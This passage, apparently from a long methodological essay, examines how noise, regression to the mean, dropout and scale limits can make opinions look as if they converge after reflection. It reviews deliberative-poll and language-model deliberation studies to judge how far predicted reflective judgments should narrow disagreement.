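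Sampling therefore removes the artifact only if the stated distributions are calibrated too. If their average variance is 2 instead of the real 6.3, the draws have a total variance of 4.7 and a standard deviation of 2.2, so the narrowing remains. If their average variance is 10, the standard deviation rises to 3.6, and sampling adds disagreement that isn't real. Language models can err in both directions. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, had GPT-4o-mini answer 84 policy questions as a member of various demographic groups, 20 times per group. The standard deviation of its answers was 0.42 below the human figure on average. When they asked the model to state each group's distribution directly, the standard deviation was 0.04 above the human figure.

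Checking calibration requires real post-reflection ratings from at least some residents. About 10% of the ratings the model gave a 10% chance should occur. Matching the overall spread is not enough. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained further on human answers. This training raised the standard deviation of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human figure. But the variance it captured in people's views on particular questions fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points, and its average error in predicting a question's mean answer grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

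Developers also have an incentive to keep the narrow predictions. With calibrated distributions, predicting the average gives a mean squared error of 6.3 against a resident's actual rating, while predicting a random draw gives 12.6, because the draw adds its own scatter to the resident's. A developer who picks the more accurate method will pick the one that removes variety. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, predicting the average human answer for everybody was more accurate than using the language model.

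### Noise in people's answers

Real ratings contain noise as well. A resident whose settled view is 6 might answer 4 after an hour in traffic, or 8 because they misread the question. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual model, in which each answer is the sum of a true value and a random error that varies between occasions.

Suppose the residents' variance of 9 consists of 6 from real differences and 3 from noise. After a weekend of discussion, they read the questions more carefully, which halves the noise to 1.5. The variance falls to 7.5, a drop of 17%, though nobody's view of the charge has changed. If a calibrated model then explains 30% of the variance in the new ratings, its predictions have a variance of 2.25. Their standard deviation is 1.5, half the original ratings' 3.0, because of careful answering and averaging together.

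The developer can separate noise from real differences by asking everybody twice before the weekend and twice after it. Errors on separate occasions are unrelated, so only real differences make people's two answers vary together, and the covariance between those answers estimates the real variance. In this example the covariance is 6 both before and after the weekend, while the correlation rises from 0.67 (6/9) to 0.80 (6/7.5). If the residents' views had converged, the covariance would have fallen. People may remember an answer they gave an hour ago, but if the two answers in a pair are several weeks apart, real changes of mind can be mistaken for noise.

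Careful answering may not halve the noise, though. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and they faced some of the same choices again in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, participants departed from their own usual choice 12 to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs. These unusual choices took longer on average than their usual ones, so haste does not seem to explain them. Participants were less consistent when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. Close calls may take longer, so the slower responses do not prove that extra time is useless, but they give little reason to assume that it halves the noise.

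On a yes-or-no question, less noise can look like a growing majority. If 80% of residents support the charge but one answer in ten is reversed by mistake, a survey will show 74% in favour (72% from supporters and 2% from opponents). When the mistakes stop, support appears to rise to 80%, although nobody has changed their mind.

For a developer who wants better training data, less noise is a benefit of reflection, because more careful answers keep the model from learning from misread questions. But less noise is not evidence of reason-driven convergence. The developer could get the same improvement more easily by averaging two immediate ratings per resident, which also halves the noise, from 3 to 1.5, with no briefing or discussion.

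Some of what statisticians call noise may also be meaningful. A resident might say 4 on Monday while thinking about the hospital cleaners and 8 on Tuesday while thinking about a child with asthma. If the resident then weighs these two real considerations together and settles on 6, their answers become steadier because of reflection in the full sense. This describes the close calls in the kidney study better than carelessness does. Repeated measurement can show that answers became steadier, but the developer would need to ask the residents for their reasons to learn why.

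Disagreement between people raises a similar problem. In *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, Kim (2026) asked three trained raters whether language models had stopped engaging with the moral conflict in a dilemma. The raters' agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.04 to 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the disagreement could also come from ambiguity or from different thresholds, Kim did not treat it as mere noise or as proof of several legitimate views. A developer who averages such ratings assumes that the disagreement is noise.

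### Extreme first answers

Some of the residents who rated the charge at 0 dislike it as much as that rating implies, but others dislike it less and answered on a bad day. Those others probably won't be having a bad day when the developer asks again, so the group's average rises. This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton noticed in the nineteenth century when he found that the children of very tall parents were, on average, shorter than their parents.

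In the example with 6 parts real difference and 3 parts noise, two thirds of a first answer's distance from the mean persists on average. Residents who first answered 0 average 2 the second time, and residents who first answered 9 average 8. The variance of the second answers is still 9, because other residents give extreme answers by chance the second time. A developer who followed only the people with extreme first answers would see their answers move toward the mean and miss the residents whose answers became extreme.

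The same thing produces a negative correlation between people's starting ratings and the changes they make. The error in the first answer raises the starting rating and lowers the change by the same amount. If the spread is equal on both occasions and the two answers have correlation *r*, the correlation between start and change is:

−√((1 − *r*) / 2)

With *r* at 0.67, the correlation is −0.41, even though no one has changed their view. With purely random answers, *r* is 0 and the correlation is −0.71. Goyal and colleagues reverse the sign and call the measure stance softening. In two deliberative polls, they found values of 0.58 and 0.53 in the control groups, and 0.59 and 0.56 among the people who deliberated. Most of the apparent softening would therefore have appeared without deliberation.

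The mistake has a long history in economics. Friedman (1992), in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, recounts how Horace Secrist grouped businesses by their size in an initial year, saw the groups' averages move closer together, and concluded that businesses were converging. In a 1933 review, the statistician Harold Hotelling pointed out that grouping the same businesses by their size in the final year would have made the averages move apart. He argued that the real test was whether the variance among individual businesses fell.

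Economists later made much the same mistake when they asked whether poor countries were catching up with rich ones. They looked for a negative relationship between a country's starting income and its later growth. In *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis*, Quah (1993) showed that this relationship could take either sign while the distribution of income across countries stayed the same. Countries can change places within the distribution without it narrowing. When Quah examined the distribution more directly, he found that incomes tended to diverge.

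Residents can also appear to moderate while their views are moving apart. Suppose discussion pushes every resident's true view 10% further from the mean of 6, and the noise variance stays at 3. The variance of the ratings rises from 9 to about 10.3, but residents who first answered 0 now average 1.6, so the most extreme opponents seem to have softened. A developer who relied on the correlation between starting rating and change would report convergence even though the city had become more divided.

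Hotelling's test avoids this error, but it assumes equal measurement error in the years compared, a problem that Friedman, in a footnote, credits the economist Moses Abramovitz with noticing. Improvements in the accuracy of the data might explain much of the fall in the spread of national productivity between 1860 and 1940. The residents who read the questions more carefully after a weekend's discussion would pass the test for the same reason, because the variance of their answers would fall by 17% even though their views had not converged.

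Regression to the mean can enter a model through its training data. Suppose the developer trains a model on pairs of immediate and later ratings from people whose views did not change. The model correctly learns that people who first give a rating of 0 later average 2, and people who first give a 9 later average 8. When it applies this rule to all the residents, the standard deviation of its predictions is 2.0, down from 3.0. This apparent convergence would come entirely from noise, even though the training data were real and every prediction was the best available guess.

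A control group that answers twice without the briefing or discussion helps reveal the problem. Its members also regress to the mean, so only movement beyond theirs can be due to the briefing and discussion. A second survey before the weekend also helps, because the developer can identify the strongest opponents from the first survey and measure their change from the second. In the original example, residents who first answered 0 average 2 in the second survey and still average 2 after the weekend, so the apparent softening disappears.

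### Missing people and missing views

Suppose that 2% of the people in a large city would object to the charge however long they discussed it. A random sample of 100 people would include no objectors with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. The developer would need a sample of 149 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If ten views each had 2% support, a sample of 100 would miss about 1.3 of them on average. Later rounds of training on a model's own output could eliminate more views.

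The right check is to count the people who hold each rare view and report a confidence interval for the view's true share. If nobody in a sample of 100 holds a view, the standard 95% interval runs from 0 to 3.6%. If two people hold it, the interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. A developer who surveyed different samples before and after reflection could therefore see the number of objectors fall from two to none without good evidence that anybody had changed their mind.

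Dropout can remove views that were in the original sample. Of the 82 people that Boerstler and colleagues recruited for their larger study, 52 answered enough to be included in the results. If the people who leave differ from those who stay, the spread changes. In the original table of 100 immediate ratings, suppose that both cleaners at 0 and half of the 18 residents at 2 cannot come back for the second survey. Even if the remaining 89 people repeat their first answers exactly, the variance falls from 7.8 to 6.2, a drop of 20%. To expose this, the developer can recalculate the first survey's variance using only the people who completed both surveys, which will show the narrowing that was present before anyone reflected.

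The spread of ratings can also change when people who first answered "no opinion" form a view during reflection. In the 2022 poll that Goyal and colleagues analysed, the share of such answers among people who deliberated fell from 7.3% to 3.3%. In a 2021 poll at American colleges, it fell from 14.0% to 3.2%. Goyal and colleagues left out anyone who did not give a number both times, and assumed that this did not bias their results. Suppose 90 residents have ratings with a mean of 6 and a variance of 9, and 10 others have no opinion until the discussion, when they all choose 6. Including the new ratings lowers the variance from 9 to 8.1, even if none of the original 90 residents changed their ratings. Reporting the new ratings separately distinguishes forming an opinion from changing one.

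Scale limits can hide disagreement even when everyone answers. Suppose the city improves the scheme and all 100 residents in the original table want to raise their rating by 3 points. They have changed their minds, but they disagree with one another as much as before. Because the scale stops at 10, everyone who started at 8 or 10 ends up at 10. The standard deviation falls from 2.8 to 2.0, and the number of residents at the top of the scale rises from 15 to 40. When this many ratings are at the top, the scale may be hiding disagreement. The developer could ask residents to compare the scheme with specific alternatives, so that those who like it most can still express differences.

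### Why variance says little about lost minorities

Losing a minority can affect the variance less than an ordinary change in measurement does. Suppose a population has a mean of 6 and a variance of 9, and 2% of residents are committed objectors at 0. Removing all of them lowers the variance by about 6%, while halving the measurement noise, which removes nobody, lowers it by 17%. A developer who investigated only large falls in variance would therefore look into the harmless change and miss that every committed objector was gone.

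Two very different populations can also have nearly the same variance. If 98 residents are at 7 and two are at 0, the variance is 0.96. If half are at 6 and half are at 8, it is 1.00. A model that replaced the first distribution with the second would slightly increase the variance but lose the small group's serious objection, leaving only mild disagreement. Goyal and colleagues cite a review that lists nine definitions of polarization, including spread, coverage and the number of separate clusters, partly because no single number can capture all these differences.

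Pooling ratings can also hide a loss of disagreement. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) compared finance executives' optimism with a language model's simulation of it over many quarters. With all the quarters pooled, the standard deviations were close, at 17.6 for the executives and 16.2 for the model. Within a typical quarter, they were 16.5 and 12.3, so the model showed about 25% less disagreement. The pooled figures include changes in the average from quarter to quarter, which can offset missing disagreement between people. Similarly, a developer who pooled ratings of twenty city proposals could miss a loss of disagreement about each one.

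Counting the residents at each position avoids these problems, but the count can be right even when the predictions are assigned to the wrong people. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling predictions among the people who answered a question leaves the distribution unchanged. A model that samples its predictions might correctly place two residents at 0, but place two retired drivers there instead of the hospital cleaners. A second model trained on those predictions could learn that 2% of residents object without connecting the objection to early shifts.

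## Deliberative polls: what reflection does to disagreement among people

The most direct evidence of how far reflection narrows real opinions comes from deliberative polls with a re-asking control, the group described earlier that only answers the questions twice. In two large polls of this kind, the spread of opinion usually fell a little after people deliberated, but it also fell a little in the control group.

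### Asking twice and deliberating

Goyal and colleagues analysed two online polls run on Stanford's deliberation platform with Meta. In 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. In 2023, 1,529 people in four countries discussed how generative AI should behave towards its users. The organisers randomly assigned people to deliberate or to join a control group. In the control groups, 6,101 people completed both surveys in 2022, and 1,094 did in 2023.

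The deliberators read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, then joined up to four sessions in groups of about 5 to 12. An automated moderator gave each speaker up to 45 seconds at a time. The groups also wrote questions for panels of experts, and everyone took the second survey after the last panel. Both surveys had 71 opinion questions in 2022 and 44 in 2023, answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

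| | 2022, deliberators | 2022, control | 2023, deliberators | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Standard deviation of the changes across questions (percentage points) | 10.1 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 3.7 |

In 2022, opinion narrowed more in the control group, which answered the survey twice without deliberating, than among the deliberators. Goyal and colleagues compared the two groups question by question and found more variance remaining among the deliberators, with a median difference of 4.0 percentage points. In 2023 the deliberators had less variance remaining, with a median difference of 1.7 points. A developer who had surveyed only the 2022 deliberators would have credited discussion with a 4% fall in disagreement, but the control group suggests that disagreement would have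 fallen further without discussion.

It isn't clear what happened in the control groups. Goyal and colleagues describe the members as reconsidering their views independently, but also call the effect panel conditioning, in which taking one survey changes how people answer the next. Less noise would be enough to explain the effect. If a third of the variance in first answers is noise, as in the earlier residents example, a fifth less noise on the second occasion would lower the total variance by almost 7%. To distinguish this from real convergence, the organisers would have needed to ask people twice on each occasion.

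The clearest effect of deliberation was to make changes in variance differ more from question to question. In the control groups, variance fell by a small and fairly similar amount on nearly every question. Among deliberators, it rose on some questions and fell sharply on others. In 2023 it fell by more than 10% on 45% of questions among deliberators, compared with 14% in the control group. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the contrast, because the two groups were about the same size in 2022 and the control group was smaller in 2023. Discussion seems to bring people together on some questions and divide them on others, which a median across questions does not show.

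Two features of the analysis limit how far these figures apply elsewhere. Goyal and colleagues counted only people who completed both surveys, and those who stayed for up to four sessions may differ from those who only filled in a second questionnaire. They also pooled people from all the countries in each poll. If, hypothetically, Brazilians and Germans disagreed about moderators in virtual worlds, a discussion among Brazilians could end in complete agreement while the pooled figures still included the difference between the two countries. People in a single city might therefore converge more than the pooled figures suggest.

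### Equal convergence, different histories

Variance can't show whether people swapped positions. Suppose five residents rate the congestion charge before and after a discussion, which could go one of two ways.

| Resident | Before | After, if views are compressed | After, if views are reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Retired driver | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Teacher | 5 | 5 | 5 |
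| Student cyclist | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Doctor | 9 | 7 | 7 |

In both cases the final ratings are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the variance falls from 8 to 2. In the first case, everybody moves halfway towards the average and the shopkeeper is still the strongest opponent. In the second, the shopkeeper has learned that shops in the neighbouring city kept their customers, and the cyclist has heard about the hospital cleaners.

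Kendall's rank correlation distinguishes the compressed case from the reshuffled one. It is the number of pairs of people who keep their order, minus the number who swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Five people make ten pairs. In the compressed case, all ten keep their order, so the correlation is 1. In the reshuffled case, the shopkeeper overtakes three people and the teacher overtakes the cyclist, so six pairs keep their order and four swap, which gives (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2. A lower correlation means more opinion mixing. Adding two points to everyone's rating, or halving everyone's distance from the average, doesn't change the correlation.

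In the 2022 poll, the median correlation was 0.248 among deliberators and 0.296 in the control group. In 2023, the medians were 0.327 and 0.385. Deliberators had the lower correlation on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023.

The effect is small, though. A correlation of 0.296 means that about 35% of pairs of participants swapped order in a group that had no briefing and no discussion. This figure includes some pairs who gave the same rating on one of the two occasions, because Goyal and colleagues break such ties at random. The median differences between the groups, 0.043 and 0.053, correspond to two to three extra swaps per hundred pairs. Most of the reordering therefore came from asking people twice, and an analyst without a control group could easily have mistaken all of it for reconsideration.

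### Whether reshuffling means reconsidering

It is plausible to read reshuffling as reconsideration and compression as conformity, as Goyal and colleagues do, but both readings have exceptions.

Noise also changes people's relative positions, both in the control groups and among deliberators. It could explain the difference between the groups only if deliberators answered less consistently than the control group, perhaps because they were tired after the final session or still torn between arguments they had just heard. If they instead answered more carefully, the lower noise would have raised their correlation, and they would have reconsidered more than the measured difference suggests. Repeating the final survey a few days later would help show which happened.

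Conformity can also reshuffle a population when people deliberate in separate rooms. Suppose a resident who starts at 3 joins a room that averages 8, while one who starts at 5 joins a room that averages 3. If both drift halfway to their room's average, the first ends at 5.5 and the second at 4, so they have swapped order without considering any arguments. Goyal and colleagues calculated the correlation across all deliberators, so such a swap would count as mixing. Calculating it within each room would remove these swaps, although people in the two polls could attend several sessions.

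An unchanged order does not show that people conformed, either. The supporter and the sceptic in the earlier example kept their order while learning from the same four reports.

More mixing than in the control group is therefore good evidence that discussion did more than move everyone towards the average, but it is little help in judging whether arguments caused the movement.

### What people said in the rooms

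Goyal and colleagues looked for the influence of arguments in transcripts of a third poll, held in 2021 with students from 38 American colleges and universities. The 617 participants discussed eight proposals in 116 groups, including a national popular vote for president and a tax on great wealth. Language models from OpenAI scored 6,232 statements from 0 (opposition) to 2 (support) for their stance on the proposal, and from 1 to 5 for both how well the speaker justified the point and how novel it was.

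They then ran a regression on 460 room-proposal pairs, relating the change in a room's average rating to these scores and adjusting for the room's starting rating, the number of statements and the proposal. Rooms whose statements were half a point more supportive finished about 0.8 points more favourable on the 0–10 scale. When justification was one point above average, the same half-point difference in support went with a change of about 1.0 point. Novelty made no detectable difference.

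On average, 28% of participants said nothing about a given proposal, and their ratings followed a similar pattern. Half a point more support was associated with a change of about 0.6 in their ratings, and justification strengthened this relationship more than it did for the whole group. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that hearing well-supported arguments matters even for people who don't speak.

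The result fits the idea that reasons persuade, but it is weak evidence. The model gave high justification scores to statements that included "examples or anecdotes", so a vivid but misleading story could score higher than a sound abstract argument. The contrast with novelty is also uncertain, because the estimate for novelty is so imprecise that its true effect could be close to that of justification. Finally, the analysis treats proposals discussed in the same room as independent observations, which may understate the uncertainty in the results.

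It is also hard to tell whether the supportive statements changed students' minds. Some students may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken in favour of their new view. Looking only at silent participants reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the speakers and the silent participants in a room may both be unusually receptive. The study had no control group and did not randomly vary the quality of the arguments. Conformity could also move people towards the views they hear in a room.

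### How partisan gaps closed

America in One Room, the 2019 poll of registered voters mentioned earlier, dealt with issues on which people had much firmer loyalties. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, staying in the same groups of about 13. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions over about the same period.

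There were two reasons to expect the weekend to divide people further. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization" predicts that discussion pushes groups towards extremes when most of the arguments favour one side and people compare themselves with like-minded friends. Partisans may also attack opposing arguments and accept those for their own side uncritically. The organisers tried to counter both tendencies by assigning people to groups at random, balancing the briefings and panels, and collecting final opinions in confidential questionnaires with no group vote.

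Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 proposals as extremely polarised, meaning that the majorities of the two parties started on opposite sides of the 0–10 scale, with at least 15% of each party at the extreme end of its side. The two parties' averages moved closer on 22 of these proposals, and on 20 the gap narrowed significantly compared with the control group. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals.

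| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

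In the first three rows, both parties moved in the same direction, and one moved further. Republicans already opposed the savings bond and became more opposed, while Democratic support fell sharply. If participants had only moved towards the average view of their politically mixed group, Republicans would have become more favourable. The pattern looks more like a shared response to something participants learned, and Democrats did raise concerns about the cost of such proposals. A slanted briefing or a persuasive expert could also have moved both parties the same way, although an advisory committee with opposing views had vetted the materials.

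The gap between party averages can shrink without the spread of opinion shrinking. For example, Democrats could disagree more with one another about the savings bond even as their average approached the Republicans'. Fishkin and colleagues also report that the people who began at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all 26 polarised proposals. Some of this convergence was inevitable, because people at the ends of a scale can only move inwards, but the movement was still significant on all 26 proposals after comparison with the control group.

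Much of the change was temporary. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same voters again in July 2020, about ten months after the event. The researchers had combined the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue area | Before the weekend | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
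| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

Between 70% and 90% of the average shift in these areas had disappeared. Over the weekend, people who started out more conservative had moved left and those who started out more liberal had moved right, but both groups largely returned to their earlier views. Compared with the control group, there seems to be no long-term effect on policy views.

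Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine a deliberative poll as a form of public consultation, since its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. In the following months, these voters returned to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign. But a developer who trains on predicted reflective judgments has to decide which of the two answers counts. A model would show much less disagreement if it correctly predicted the voters' views on the Sunday afternoon in Dallas than if it correctly predicted their views in July 2020, when nearly all the original disagreement had returned.

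### Agreement with the help of a mediator

People can also reflect on one another's views without meeting. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), built a language-model system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group, usually five British residents, each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafts several statements meant to win the whole group's support and predicts how each member would rank them. The members rank the best drafts, criticise the winner, then rank revised statements.

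Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side. A group split three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. Across three sets of groups, average agreement rose by about eight points. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Eight points is a modest change. One person switching to the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average is equivalent to a net one such switch in every five discussions. The measure also ignores how strongly people hold their views. A group could become unanimous because one member moved from slightly against to slightly in favour, which would hardly change the variance of its views.

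The 372 members of this study's comparison group read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statements, and their agreement did not change. Learning what others thought was therefore not enough to produce convergence. Tessler and colleagues recruited this group separately, which makes the comparison weaker than random assignment would, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

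The movement favoured the side that was larger at the start. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. This happened even though the system's statements gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. The minority made up 29% of members on average, and an analysis of the text found that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

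Tessler and colleagues tested whether people moved towards the majority because they had read too many statements that leaned that way. They found no relationship between the share of such statements and movement to the majority's side. A similar test found no significant evidence that the model's slant explained the direction in which people moved. Neither result rules out a modest effect, and measuring which side a statement leans towards may miss subtler influences, such as which objections it mentions first.

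The slant matters because the same system mediated every group. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, all the groups discussed the same nine questions without expert testimony. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that views shifted in a common direction on five of the nine questions. Good arguments that occur to many groups would produce such shifts, but a slant in the shared mediator could also produce them.

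### Talking to a model instead of other people

*DeliberationBench* tested deliberation with a language model instead of other people. Its researchers asked 4,088 Americans for their views on proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, 65 proposals in all, including some from America in One Room and the 2023 poll on generative AI. Three quarters of the participants then discussed their topic with one of six language models, and the rest talked to a model about travel. The discussions averaged ten minutes.

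Average opinion on a proposal tended to move in the same direction after people discussed it with a model as it had in the deliberative polls. This association was statistically significant for both the political and the AI questions, and it did not appear among people who talked about travel. The six models had much the same effect, even though people rated some as far more enjoyable than others.

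Unlike the original polls, the conversations did not reduce disagreement. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls, but after the conversations it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the AI questions. The rise was significant compared with participants' own earlier answers but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is safer to conclude that the conversations failed to narrow opinion than that they widened it. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations (+0.03).

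The polls' figure of −0.13 is itself a simple before-and-after comparison. If the initial standard deviation was about 3 points, variance fell by 8 or 9%, close to the 9.3% that Goyal and colleagues found among the 2023 deliberators. In that year's control group, variance fell by 5.8% when people were asked twice, which on the same assumption would account for about 0.09 of the 0.13. The conversations may have produced less narrowing than the polls mostly because they lacked this effect of re-asking. Their two surveys were minutes apart, so people could remember their earlier answers.

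The researchers suggest instead that models tend to give people the answers they want to hear, while a stranger from the other party does not. They didn't test this. Whatever the reason, a process can match the average result of deliberation without matching its effect on disagreement, so a developer who validates a predictor only against average shifts could miss an error in the spread of views.

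### Thinking alone

None of these studies tests whether people agree more after thinking alone about a moral question. The re-asking controls come closest, but they are a poor substitute. Nobody told their members to reflect, so some may have thought about the questions for days while others may have forgotten them. The questions were also more about virtual worlds and chatbots than about moral problems such as whether it is permissible to break a promise to prevent a greater harm.

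The limited evidence gives little reason to expect much convergence from solitary reflection. Fishkin and colleagues cite two earlier studies that tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, and people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. If order effects survive reflection, as they did among Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers, people who met the cases in different orders have no particular reason to converge. These studies therefore do not support a developer's prediction of strong agreement after solitary reflection.

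### How much narrowing to expect

For questions like those in the two polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, a reasonable starting expectation is that variance will be 4 to 9% lower after deliberation, and that asking people twice without deliberation would produce most or all of that fall. In the residents' example, the predicted standard deviation drops from 2.8 to 0.6, which reduces variance by about 95%. Variance on a typical question in the 2022 poll fell by 4%, and the standard deviation of these changes across questions was about 10 percentage points, so the predicted fall is about nine standard deviations larger than the typical one.

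The predictions could still be right despite that comparison, because the residents live in one city and disagree largely about a fact that a neighbouring trial has settled. Questions in the two polls rarely had such a decisive answer, and no discussion could remove the differences between 32 countries. But the comparison shows how unusual the residents' case would have to be. The developer should be able to name the information that would lead nearly everyone to agree, and should expect less convergence among residents who already know it. Lindell, in a handbook chapter on deliberation and opinion change, notes that people who know less about an issue tend to change their opinions more.

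The expected narrowing also depends heavily on the question. *Deliberation and polarization* (2023) reviews eighty papers from several disciplines. By Goyal and colleagues' account, about half found that polarisation increased and half found that it decreased. Even within one poll that used one procedure, variance rose on 39% of questions and fell on the rest. A realistic predictor should therefore show disagreement increasing on some questions. A predictor that narrows disagreement by a similar amount on every question resembles the control groups more than the deliberators, and a strong model prior or the averaging of predictions could also produce such a uniform drop.

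The procedure matters as much. Reading other people's opinions did not change how much people agreed, but working on a common statement increased agreement. A weekend with political opponents closed party gaps that a short conversation with a model did not. A developer who asks a model to predict a resident's view after reflection should therefore specify who the resident talks to, what they read and when the reflection ends, so that the prediction can be compared with the views of people who went through the same process.

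## Experiments and measures that test whether reasons caused the change

In a discussion, people usually hear arguments and learn others' positions at the same time. When a shopkeeper says the congestion charge would ruin her, the other residents hear an objection and also learn where she stands, and either could change their minds. The transcripts that Goyal and colleagues scored could provide only weak evidence of which mattered. An experiment can separate the two by giving one group only the arguments and another group only the other residents' positions. If ratings converge only in the group that received arguments, pressure from other residents can't explain the convergence.

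### Arguments or other people's opinions

Social psychologists worked on this problem in the 1970s because groups often finish a discussion with a more extreme average opinion than they started with. According to persuasive-arguments theory, this happens because discussion brings up arguments that some members hadn't thought of, most of which favour the side the majority already prefers. According to social comparison theory, members care how they appear, so those who discover that they lag behind the group move further in the direction it admires. When most members start on the same side, both theories predict the same shift.

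In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, who developed the argument theory, tested a case where the predictions differ. They split groups into two camps of similar size that favoured opposite sides. Discussion should widen the gap between the camps if people compare themselves with their own camp, but narrow it if they respond to arguments, because each camp hears points it hadn't considered. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the gap shrank greatly, while the usual shift towards extremes was small by comparison.

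The gap would also have closed if people had merely drifted towards the average of the whole group, so the result doesn't rule out conformity. But such drift doesn't obviously explain why the camps moved less on popular topics, where members had presumably heard most of the arguments already.

Another of Burnstein and Vinokur's experiments, from 1975, showed why the two influences are hard to separate. Students learned how other people had chosen in a dilemma. Those who then had time to think about it shifted their own choice, while those who had to think about a different dilemma did not. Learning the others' choices seems to have changed students' own choices by prompting them to imagine the reasons behind what others chose. A resident who sees that most neighbours rated the charge at 8 may likewise wonder what they know, and think of a good argument that nobody gave her.

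*Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* argues that persuasive arguments alone adequately explain polarization. It replies to Sanders and Baron, who thought that social comparison motivated the shift and arguments made it easier. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis found that both processes contributed and that arguments tended to have the larger effect.

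Talking can also change a speaker's own view. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others do so. Repeatedly expressing a view made it more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. So if people who discuss the charge end up with different views from people who only read about it, we can't attribute the whole difference to hearing new arguments.

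### Convergence without arguments

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, ran the opposite test, in which people saw one another's answers but not the reasons for them. They asked 144 students factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, and had them estimate each answer five times. Between estimates, some students saw the average of their group's answers, some saw every member's answer, and some saw nothing. Among students who saw other people's answers, estimates converged and confidence rose, but the collective estimate did not become more accurate.

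This kind of convergence can look like learning, because of a simple identity:

Average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 110, 130 and 150. Their average is 130, so the group's squared error is 900. The individual squared errors average 1,167, which is the group's 900 plus the variance of the guesses, 267. If all three then adopt the group average, each person's squared error is 900. The average individual error has fallen, although nobody has learned anything about the true value and the group is as wrong as before. A developer who checked only individual accuracy could mistake this copying for reasoning.

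Copying can still be sensible. Someone with no idea of Switzerland's population density should give some weight to eleven other guesses. It is less clear what a resident should infer from her neighbours' ratings of the charge, since they mix beliefs about shops with judgments about how much the hospital cleaners matter. Other people's opinions also don't always have this effect, as Tessler and colleagues' comparison group showed.

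### Removing the facts from a conversation

Language models make it easier to run experiments on arguments, because a researcher can change one instruction and keep the rest of a conversation much the same. The best-known series of these experiments is about belief in conspiracy theories. Psychologists had often explained this belief by needs, such as the need for control or uniqueness, which would mean that evidence could do almost nothing to change it.

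Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and the study kept those who gave a rating above 50. In the first experiment, a random 60% of participants then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers gave the model each participant's reasons and instructed it to argue against the theory. The other participants talked to the model about something unrelated. Across the studies, the conversations averaged 8.4 minutes.

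In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, a difference of 1.15 standard deviations. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points, or 0.79 standard deviations. Two months after the first experiment, belief had not significantly rebounded. Since everyone started above 50, regression to the mean would lower belief somewhat in both groups, but belief in the control groups fell by only 1 to 3%.

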